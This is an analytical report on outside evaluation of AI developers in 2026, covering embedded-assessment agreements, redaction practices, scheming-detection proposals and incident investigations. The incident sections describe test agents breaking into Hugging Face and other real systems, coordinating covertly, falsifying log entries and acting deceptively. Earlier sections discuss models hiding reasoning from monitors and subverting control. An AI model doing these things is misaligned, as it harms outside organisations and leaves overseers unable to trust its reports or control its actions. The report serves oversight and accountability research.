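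METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, calls the pilot "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date" and does not mention the silent exit option. The description may be fair, since METR had more direct access than in its earlier work. But METR wrote in the risk report that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

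### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR's other exercise that spring was mainly a review of documents. Anthropic had published a risk report in February 2026, and METR reviewed the section on whether its models could automate research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix that describes the process:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
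|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic shared a non-public document with more of the evidence behind its claims |
| 25 March | METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements |
| 14 April | METR sent a draft of the review |
| 27 April | METR sent two versions of the finished review |

A small team at METR discussed the material with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. From an earlier review, the team also had five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report, as well as answers to more than two dozen questions.

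Anthropic had more control over this review than the four companies had over the *Frontier Risk Report*. Under a nondisclosure agreement, it could redact sensitive information and veto publication, but it did neither. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so a veto would probably have attracted attention. METR wants future agreements to limit companies to redactions.

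The review's two versions differ because Anthropic planned to correct its report. The original review covers the report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated one accounts for the expected corrections. The more important correction concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, which the company used as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a danger threshold. One survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

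Five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. The original review called this a significant issue. The updated version left it out because METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR also removed a minor complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements.

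METR recommends that readers use the original. This is good advice, because the updated version's rating for how well Anthropic had presented its evidence shows no problem. With both versions, readers can see what the outside reviewers found and what they expected the company to do about it.

Anthropic also checked selectively, following up only with staff whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR also did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave other non-public evidence out of its report.

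### Deeper access and heavier redaction

Anthropic gave METR much deeper access later in the year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

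The public could see much less of the evidence. The redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

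Readers can use a redaction statement of this kind to judge how much they have to take on trust, but not whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for other experts to see it. One solution would be to give a second evaluator the same confidential material and publish both sets of conclusions. In its letter, the Forum makes a related request, that companies use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.

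METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that day, covering the company's August report. Anthropic again had the right to redact, but gave METR a private version of the report. METR says its review describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

### The case for testing earlier checkpoints

In 2025, critics faulted OpenAI for testing early checkpoints rather than the models it released. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint is also inadequate, at least for detecting scheming. A scheming model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them.

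According to Apollo, such a model can pass its final tests only if it is skilled enough to avoid obvious misbehavior while its developers can oversee it, and if its reasoning is too obscure for evaluators to work out what it would do in other circumstances.

An earlier checkpoint might not meet both conditions. Suppose that halfway through training, a model writes in its reasoning that it will cooperate only while it is being watched. Further training might remove that intention, or it might only teach the model to stop writing about it. In the second case, the final checkpoint would look safe, and evaluators could find the problem only by testing the earlier one.

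The argument depends on scheming being easier to detect during training than afterwards. Apollo thinks this is likely but is very uncertain. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen scheming of this kind emerge in the wild, so researchers don't know how to test for it properly even with full access. A worrying result from an early checkpoint could be a false alarm if later training really solved the problem.

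Apollo proposes starting with a fixed set of tests that the evaluator sends to the company. The company would run them on its intermediate checkpoints and return the records. Companies could do this immediately, but the evaluator would have to trust them to run the tests as written and return every record. Apollo would prefer to query the checkpoints directly, because its staff could then investigate anything unexpected.

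Later assessments could include the training data and the decisions staff made during training. For example, staff who notice disturbing reasoning might train the model on examples of more pleasant reasoning. Doing this once could be a sensible repair, but doing it every time a problem appeared might teach the model to hide its reasoning. An evaluator who saw only the final model, or even all of its training data, could miss this, so a log of what staff saw and how they responded would help.

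Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if companies accepted the argument. Readers can judge most of the reasoning, but some supporting claims are harder to check, such as Apollo's impression that alignment work during model development is rushed and short of resources. Apollo notes that companies already do some of this monitoring. However, they cannot easily convince outsiders that they found nothing, because the evidence is confidential.

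UK AISI has suggested testing whenever a model beats the previous best results, during training or after release, and again after significant changes to the system, such as letting users train the model further. An outside development, such as a better scaffold from another company, could also be a reason to test again.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. An evaluator with access to word probabilities could work out details of a model's design, and one who found a way around its safeguards could leak the method. In the worst case, a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think companies can manage most of these risks. They suggest temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and access through interfaces that keep the model on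 the company's own servers.

Trade secrets are harder to protect when they are short. Apollo Research points out that training data is mainly valuable in bulk, so a company can let evaluators study it on company computers and restrict how much they take away. But a new training method may fit into a few sentences that an evaluator can remember, so the company has to rely on a nondisclosure agreement. It may be especially cautious with evaluators who also work with its competitors, although evaluators build their expertise by working with several companies.

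Evaluations of a nearly finished model can delay its release, and the company's engineers have to set up access and answer questions. Apollo expects assessments during training to cause less delay because they can run alongside the company's own work. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and describes them as a complement to internal testing.

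Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that access arrangements should protect evaluators' confidential information as well as companies'. An evaluator who tests a model through the company's service normally sends the company every question in readable form. If those questions later ended up in training data, a future model could score well by remembering the answers.

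The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the company would then have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. In an August 2026 technical report, researchers said they knew of no case in which a company had given an outside evaluator a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). They tried a system designed to keep both the model and the questions confidential. Their live test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described as the fastest and cheapest model in its series. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large-scale testing.

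## Embedded assessments at OpenAI: pledge, contract and practice

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer's systems for weeks or months. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators do this with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November, and by early December it was in a public dispute with one of them. Outsiders can therefore compare what OpenAI promised with the terms it agreed to and, to a small extent, with what it delivered.

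### The September pledges

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He also said in the essay that Anthropic was giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by pledging "employee-like access" for independent evaluators.

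Altman's phrase is too vague to serve as a protocol. An engineer who trains models can open files that a salesperson at the same company cannot, and the phrase doesn't specify whose access an evaluator's would resemble. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research interpreted the companies' commitments as covering training, evaluation and deployment. It called embedded evaluations a good first step, but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

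Within a week, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also tried to make the promise more specific by setting conditions for evaluators entering the two companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). OpenAI published its own expectations on 22 September, listing four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles. Constantin reports that the principles included time for the company to fix findings before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how carefully the company tests its models.

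In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo explained why it wanted to work inside companies. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For instance, a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model and how staff respond to its alarms. An evaluator who only sends questions to a finished model cannot check any of this, so Apollo concluded that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's.

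When Amodei made the pledge, METR's evaluators were already on site at Anthropic, partway through the assessment described in the previous section. Their stay ended in October, so this assessment alone does not fulfil a pledge of permanent access.

### Transluce's terms

Transluce published its terms on 13 November, three days before OpenAI announced the whole program. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work, starting in early December. Transluce staff will review the tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking that OpenAI runs late in a model's development, to find out how well the tests detect these behaviors. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

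Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read their unedited reasoning and run some of its own tests on them. It will also see selected internal evaluations, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce could use these materials to check fidelity as well as validity, by comparing the transcripts with OpenAI's written account of what its staff did. Whether it can do so depends partly on who selects the evaluations and transcripts.

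OpenAI is not paying Transluce or its staff, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and the company can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable when outsiders will handle trade secrets. But it gives OpenAI influence over who assesses it, so readers would need to know if it turned anyone down.

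Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Someone rating how closely an evaluation followed its protocol needs a record of deviations, and few evaluators have promised anything this close to one. Transluce's account would show, for example, whether it failed to examine a model because it ran out of time or because OpenAI refused access.

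Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI will receive the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results on internal-only models. If it found that OpenAI's tests caught deception in every released model but missed it in the internal one, the public would see only the results for the released models.

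An unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and this committee. However, the committee is part of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It expects to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, although the two sides have not finalized the details.

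### Apollo, METR and Goodfire

According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months on Apollo's assessment, with "scoped rules of access". If all six work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with roughly 28 for METR's assessment at Anthropic.

The team is investigating subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. Apollo had set out four claims that a developer must be able to make in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), and the pilot has a matching area of inquiry for each:

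| Claim | Evidence that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion | Training data, scoring rules, checkpoints and records of staff interventions |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion | Past results and the chance to run new tests |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Records of internal use and of what the monitoring flagged |
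| Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion | Unedited reasoning and tests of the monitors |

The claims depend on one another. A company that finds no subversion in its internal records learns little if the model could have hidden its reasoning from the monitors. An assessor who confirmed only the claim about training would still not know whether the model had learned subversion from an incentive nobody had identified.

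*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rules on publication. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three areas. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

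Conversations with employees have tighter rules. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against an evaluator publishing one employee's mistaken impression, but it also lets a company keep an accurate account out of the report if the only evidence is what an employee said.

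METR's first assessment concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at tasks. METR will look for misaligned behavior in this run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints and examine transcripts and monitoring records. Within the agreed limits, METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another test of the company's monitoring systems.

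Unlike the other three assessments, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its staff will analyze the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI will use the findings to make its models safer. Goodfire will publish some of them as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes the help. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well improve safety, but it provides less of an outside check than the other assessments.

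OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for all this work, with sections on scoping, dispute resolution, employee discussions, publication, and conflicts of interest. The conflicts section covers cooling-off periods as well as disclosure. Recent or future employment was a weak point in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, which Transluce will use to document its conditions.

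### Whether this is employee-like access

OpenAI presented the program as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in late September. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that the company did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. He concludes that the agreements fall short of that pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only with employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

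This rule could discourage the people with the most to tell from speaking up. An engineer who thinks a colleague ran a safety test badly would have to let the company know before explaining why. Von Arx argues more broadly that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator can request a document only if they know or suspect that it exists, while employees learn much of what they know by overhearing discussions.

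OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Even if that is true, an evaluator could see one training run in unusual detail and still know much less about the company than an ordinary employee.

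Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety employee, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had recently fired him and two colleagues who worked on safety, so he may have a grievance. He also had direct experience of how the company deals with outside evaluators, having been the technical contact for two who investigated a security incident involving its models. He thinks embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and are not there "to do a specific job", but all four agreements assign auditors a specific job.

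### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, who called Meinke's account a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued.

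Meinke described the full scope and Chen the initial access, so both statements could be accurate if OpenAI planned to start with part of one model's training and had not yet committed to anything further. Chen's reply confirms that the parties were still negotiating access more than two weeks after OpenAI announced the program.

The published terms support Apollo on the scope of access. OpenAI wrote that Apollo would assess the four claims in two stages. For the first stage alone, it promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviors. Access to one part of one model's training is narrower than this, even as a starting point. But the words "selected" and "relevant" give OpenAI a lot of discretion, and without the full agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether it required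 the company to provide more.

METR's agreement avoids this problem because it covers a single named training run. If OpenAI gives METR the access described for that run, it will have kept to the terms, even if the assessment reveals little about OpenAI's other models. A narrow promise is easier to keep, and readers can see its limits before the work starts. If OpenAI meant Apollo's work to be equally narrow, it should have said so in the announcement.

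Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo quoted by Faisal, it concluded that the access is less than OpenAI announced and "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". This seems right if Meinke's description is accurate. Apollo could use records from part of one model's training to look for harmful incentives in that part, but not to check whether models had attempted subversion during internal use.

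An invented example shows how much a narrow scope weakens a clean result. Suppose a model's training has ten parts, and there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them contains an incentive for subversion. The assessors examine one part, chosen at random, with a method that never misses anything. If the incentive exists, they have a 90% chance of finding nothing. After a clean result, the probability that it exists is (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5), or about 47%, so four months of flawless work would have lowered the estimate by only about three percentage points. If the company chose which part to show them, a clean result might be even less informative. Finding an incentive would be informative however narrow the scope.

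Both sides have an interest in how the public sees the dispute. Apollo has long argued for deeper access and may hope that publicity will help it get that, though it risks annoying a company whose cooperation it needs. It had also accepted terms that, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), it had earlier described as insufficient for a credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight and argued that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organizations like Apollo, so a failed pilot would weaken its case. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

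The talks were continuing as of 5 December. Apollo's right to describe its limits may already have helped, because the public learned about the disagreement while OpenAI could still widen the scope. When METR assessed four companies in the spring, any of them could have withdrawn without public notice.

### Pledge, terms and practice compared

A September 2026 paper from GovAI, an AI governance research organization, lists seven design questions for embedded assessments: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms, disclosure and escalation. The table applies them to OpenAI's pledge and to the two agreements with the most public detail. "Unknown" means public evidence does not answer the question.

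| Question | September pledge | Apollo's agreement | Transluce's agreement | Practice by 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training, evaluation and deployment, as Apollo understood it | Four claims about subversion, in two stages | OpenAI's late-stage alignment tests | Apollo: disputed. Transluce: unknown |
| Information gathering | "Employee-like access" | Selected models, checkpoints and records; pre-approved employees | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and documents | Apollo: less than it expected. Transluce: unknown |
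| Duration | Unknown | Four months | Six weeks | Too early to tell |
| Timing | Unknown | During training, evaluation and internal use | From early December, partly on records of past runs | Unknown |
| Terms | Unknown | Payment unknown | No payment; OpenAI approves staff and provides computing | Unknown |
| Disclosure | Unknown | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo may describe its limits | One public report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | No reports yet; Apollo has publicly described a limit |
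| Escalation | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | Talks continue; use of any formal route unknown |

The agreements fall short of the pledge most clearly on information gathering. Transluce states this, and the list of pre-approved employees suggests the same for Apollo. The pledge has been broken or at least delayed, but evaluators who now carry out the agreements exactly would still score 100% for adherence. The possible adherence failure is in the scope of Apollo's assessment, where the company may be delivering less than it announced.

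The assessment's scope is also essential. Apollo might still reach a sound conclusion about most of the claims in three months instead of four, but it could not reach one about internal use, even in a year, if it saw only part of one model's training.

### What a limited pilot is worth

The Brookings Institution, a think tank, argues that a company's announcement that it has given outsiders access is not evidence that a model is safe. The outsiders must first examine something relevant and report their findings in enough detail for others to judge. This matters most while a pilot is running, because the company can already cite the evaluators' presence but they cannot yet publish their conclusions.

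Mowshowitz argues that people should be glad the program exists, since OpenAI set it up voluntarily and chose credible partners to investigate important questions. Starting small also makes sense, because letting outsiders handle unreleased models creates security problems and a short trial lets both sides find out which rules work before they expand it. Six weeks may be long enough for Transluce to discover that a particular test misses obvious deception, and OpenAI could fix that test even if it never meets the wider pledge.

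This defense is stronger for Transluce than for Apollo. Transluce described a modest task, stated the limits in advance and does not claim to assess the whole company. Apollo's four claims are the kind a developer would want to cite to argue that a model is safe, so a partial assessment is easier to mistake for a complete one. Apollo could reduce that risk by giving a separate verdict on each claim and marking any it could not assess.

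A pilot also has to lead to something larger to count as a first step towards employee-like access. The follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027, will be an early test. Transluce should have published its list of requests and refusals by then, so readers can check whether the new agreement grants what OpenAI refused the first time.

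## Incident investigations: tests that did not run as designed

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers learned that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A company can keep most departures from a test protocol to itself, but a break-in like this is harder to keep private. The accounts that followed give much more detail about how the tests ran than system cards usually do.

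### OpenAI's ExploitGym run

The ExploitGym benchmark tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task specifies the flaw, and the model proves success by retrieving a "flag", data that the target system protects. In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days. About 700 of them went on to attack the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

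OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But the agents all installed software from the same internal server, which was not designed to keep its users apart, and about 1,200 of them used it to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. The test clearly did not run as designed, which affected what it could measure as well as its security. A score for a single agent assumes separate attempts, and the researchers concluded that the group reached milestones that one agent probably could not have reached alone.

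Some of the tasks were also impossible. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. They included these tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. An evaluator who ran them as written would have followed the protocol, so this is a problem of validity rather than fidelity. If 35 of 100 tasks are impossible, a model that solves 40 tasks scores 40%, although it has solved 62% of the solvable ones.

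The impossible tasks also seem to have encouraged the misbehavior. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among the hardest 22% (reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The scoring may also have differed from the published benchmark. OpenAI told the agents that they would fail if they used anything but the specified flaw. The agents expected the scorer to check this, based on the ExploitGym paper. As Wijk and colleagues understood it, OpenAI had not implemented the check, so a correct flag would have counted as a success however the agent had obtained it. In the example above, a model that improperly obtained the flags for all 35 impossible tasks would have scored 75% instead of 40%.

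If the agents read the paper correctly, OpenAI departed from the benchmark's published design, though it may still have followed its own unpublished test plan. The investigators did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, so it is unclear whether the missing check raised any scores.

### Missed warnings

OpenAI had earlier signs that its agents were not properly isolated. Its staff said at a security conference in August that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on the shared server, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the server. It let experiments restart on 7 July, and agents were communicating again within about a day.

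The switch had erased the old messages but had not stopped agents from sending new ones. OpenAI might have found this before the restart if its staff had tried to send a message between two test agents.

OpenAI then took about a week to learn of the attack, according to Forlini. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

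Forlini also notes that OpenAI's 37-page report on the incident does not include the prompt its researchers gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that evaluators can use as they are or change. Without the exact wording, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the standard prompts, or whether any changes affected how the agents understood the limits of the task.

### The outside investigation

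OpenAI invited three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered matters such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior.

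The agreement excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes worked. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although agents later compromised more of its own infrastructure. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI's staff had followed the company's testing procedures or who should have checked the isolation. For that, readers have to rely on OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication. Confirming its claims was outside their scope.

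METR had recently described what a full investigation of such an incident would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators had much less:

| What METR said a full investigation needs | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack |
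| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, but no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| Staff interviews | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was outside the scope |
| Possibly weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR had also said that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and this one did. OpenAI published its report and the investigators published theirs on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

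The evidence improved because the investigators pointed out gaps in it. For the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, tried to find the agent that had written each one, and estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other outside evaluators could use the same kind of check when a company chooses which logs they see.

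Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The AI agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. A model from another developer could have usefully checked a sample of the transcripts.

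About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they might have missed subtler ones. Anyone who uses logs to check whether a test followed its protocol therefore needs a copy that the tested model cannot alter.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, as Anthropic could in METR's later assessment of its research. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they mention. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments.

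The investigators thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations of such incidents. In a footnote, they acknowledge that knowing their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

Some critics argued that the investigators could not be independent under OpenAI's terms. The company could redact the report, and it could refuse them access to the next incident if it disliked what they wrote. These critics wanted outsiders to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. They thought the investigators had done well under the circumstances.

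The critics are right that the report can't show that nothing else went wrong, because OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions and selected the transcripts. But the report is still good evidence for what it covers. It contains several findings that embarrass OpenAI, including the apparently missing scoring check, and the investigators were frank about the weaknesses in their own work. It is a reasonable precedent for quick first investigations, but these shouldn't replace full ones.

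### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching their records. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. In one, the model had also uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems had run it.

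Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner whose test environments it was using, and said neither company had known about the connection. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

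In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed the transcripts involved, and Anthropic identified them only in August, while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Together, the four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

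These tests needed a closed network because Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards to measure their full ability, but nobody had confirmed that the network was closed. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every possible route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the runs would each have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Some of the test results may have been wrong as well. In two of the three incidents disclosed in July, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target it was supposed to attack. If the test environment was at fault, counting those runs as model failures would be a Type III error.

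### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In its view, the models were "arguably reasonably" mistaken about whether their targets were real. It based this view on their written reasoning, in which they often referred to the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic changed its mind after experiments in which its researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and altered the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5 still took much the same actions when it had clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing, and that the company had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

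In the experiments, researchers also reran the newest model involved, an internal research model, from earlier points in the incident, and it usually continued its attack. This undermined a reassuring finding from July that the model had stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better in this situation, but the model may have stopped by luck.

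Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But if the company had fixed only the network, it would have missed an important finding about how its models behave. It has since added tests for this behavior to its pre-release checks, including a misconfigured exercise that the model cannot solve without going outside its permitted targets.

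Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen worked reliably. However, monitors that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. The AI agents that analyzed the Hugging Face attack had also accepted other agents' accounts too readily. An automated reviewer checking whether a test was isolated should therefore look at the network records before reading the model's explanation.

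METR agreed to investigate all four incidents. Its initial agreement with Anthropic was for eight weeks, but Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. METR could examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who were free to share confidential information. These terms were much broader than those OpenAI had offered for the Hugging Face investigation.

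### Tests with planned internet access

The UK's AISI had a similar problem in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because internet access was part of the test's design, following the protocol more closely would not have prevented the harm. AISI no longer allows internet access by default.

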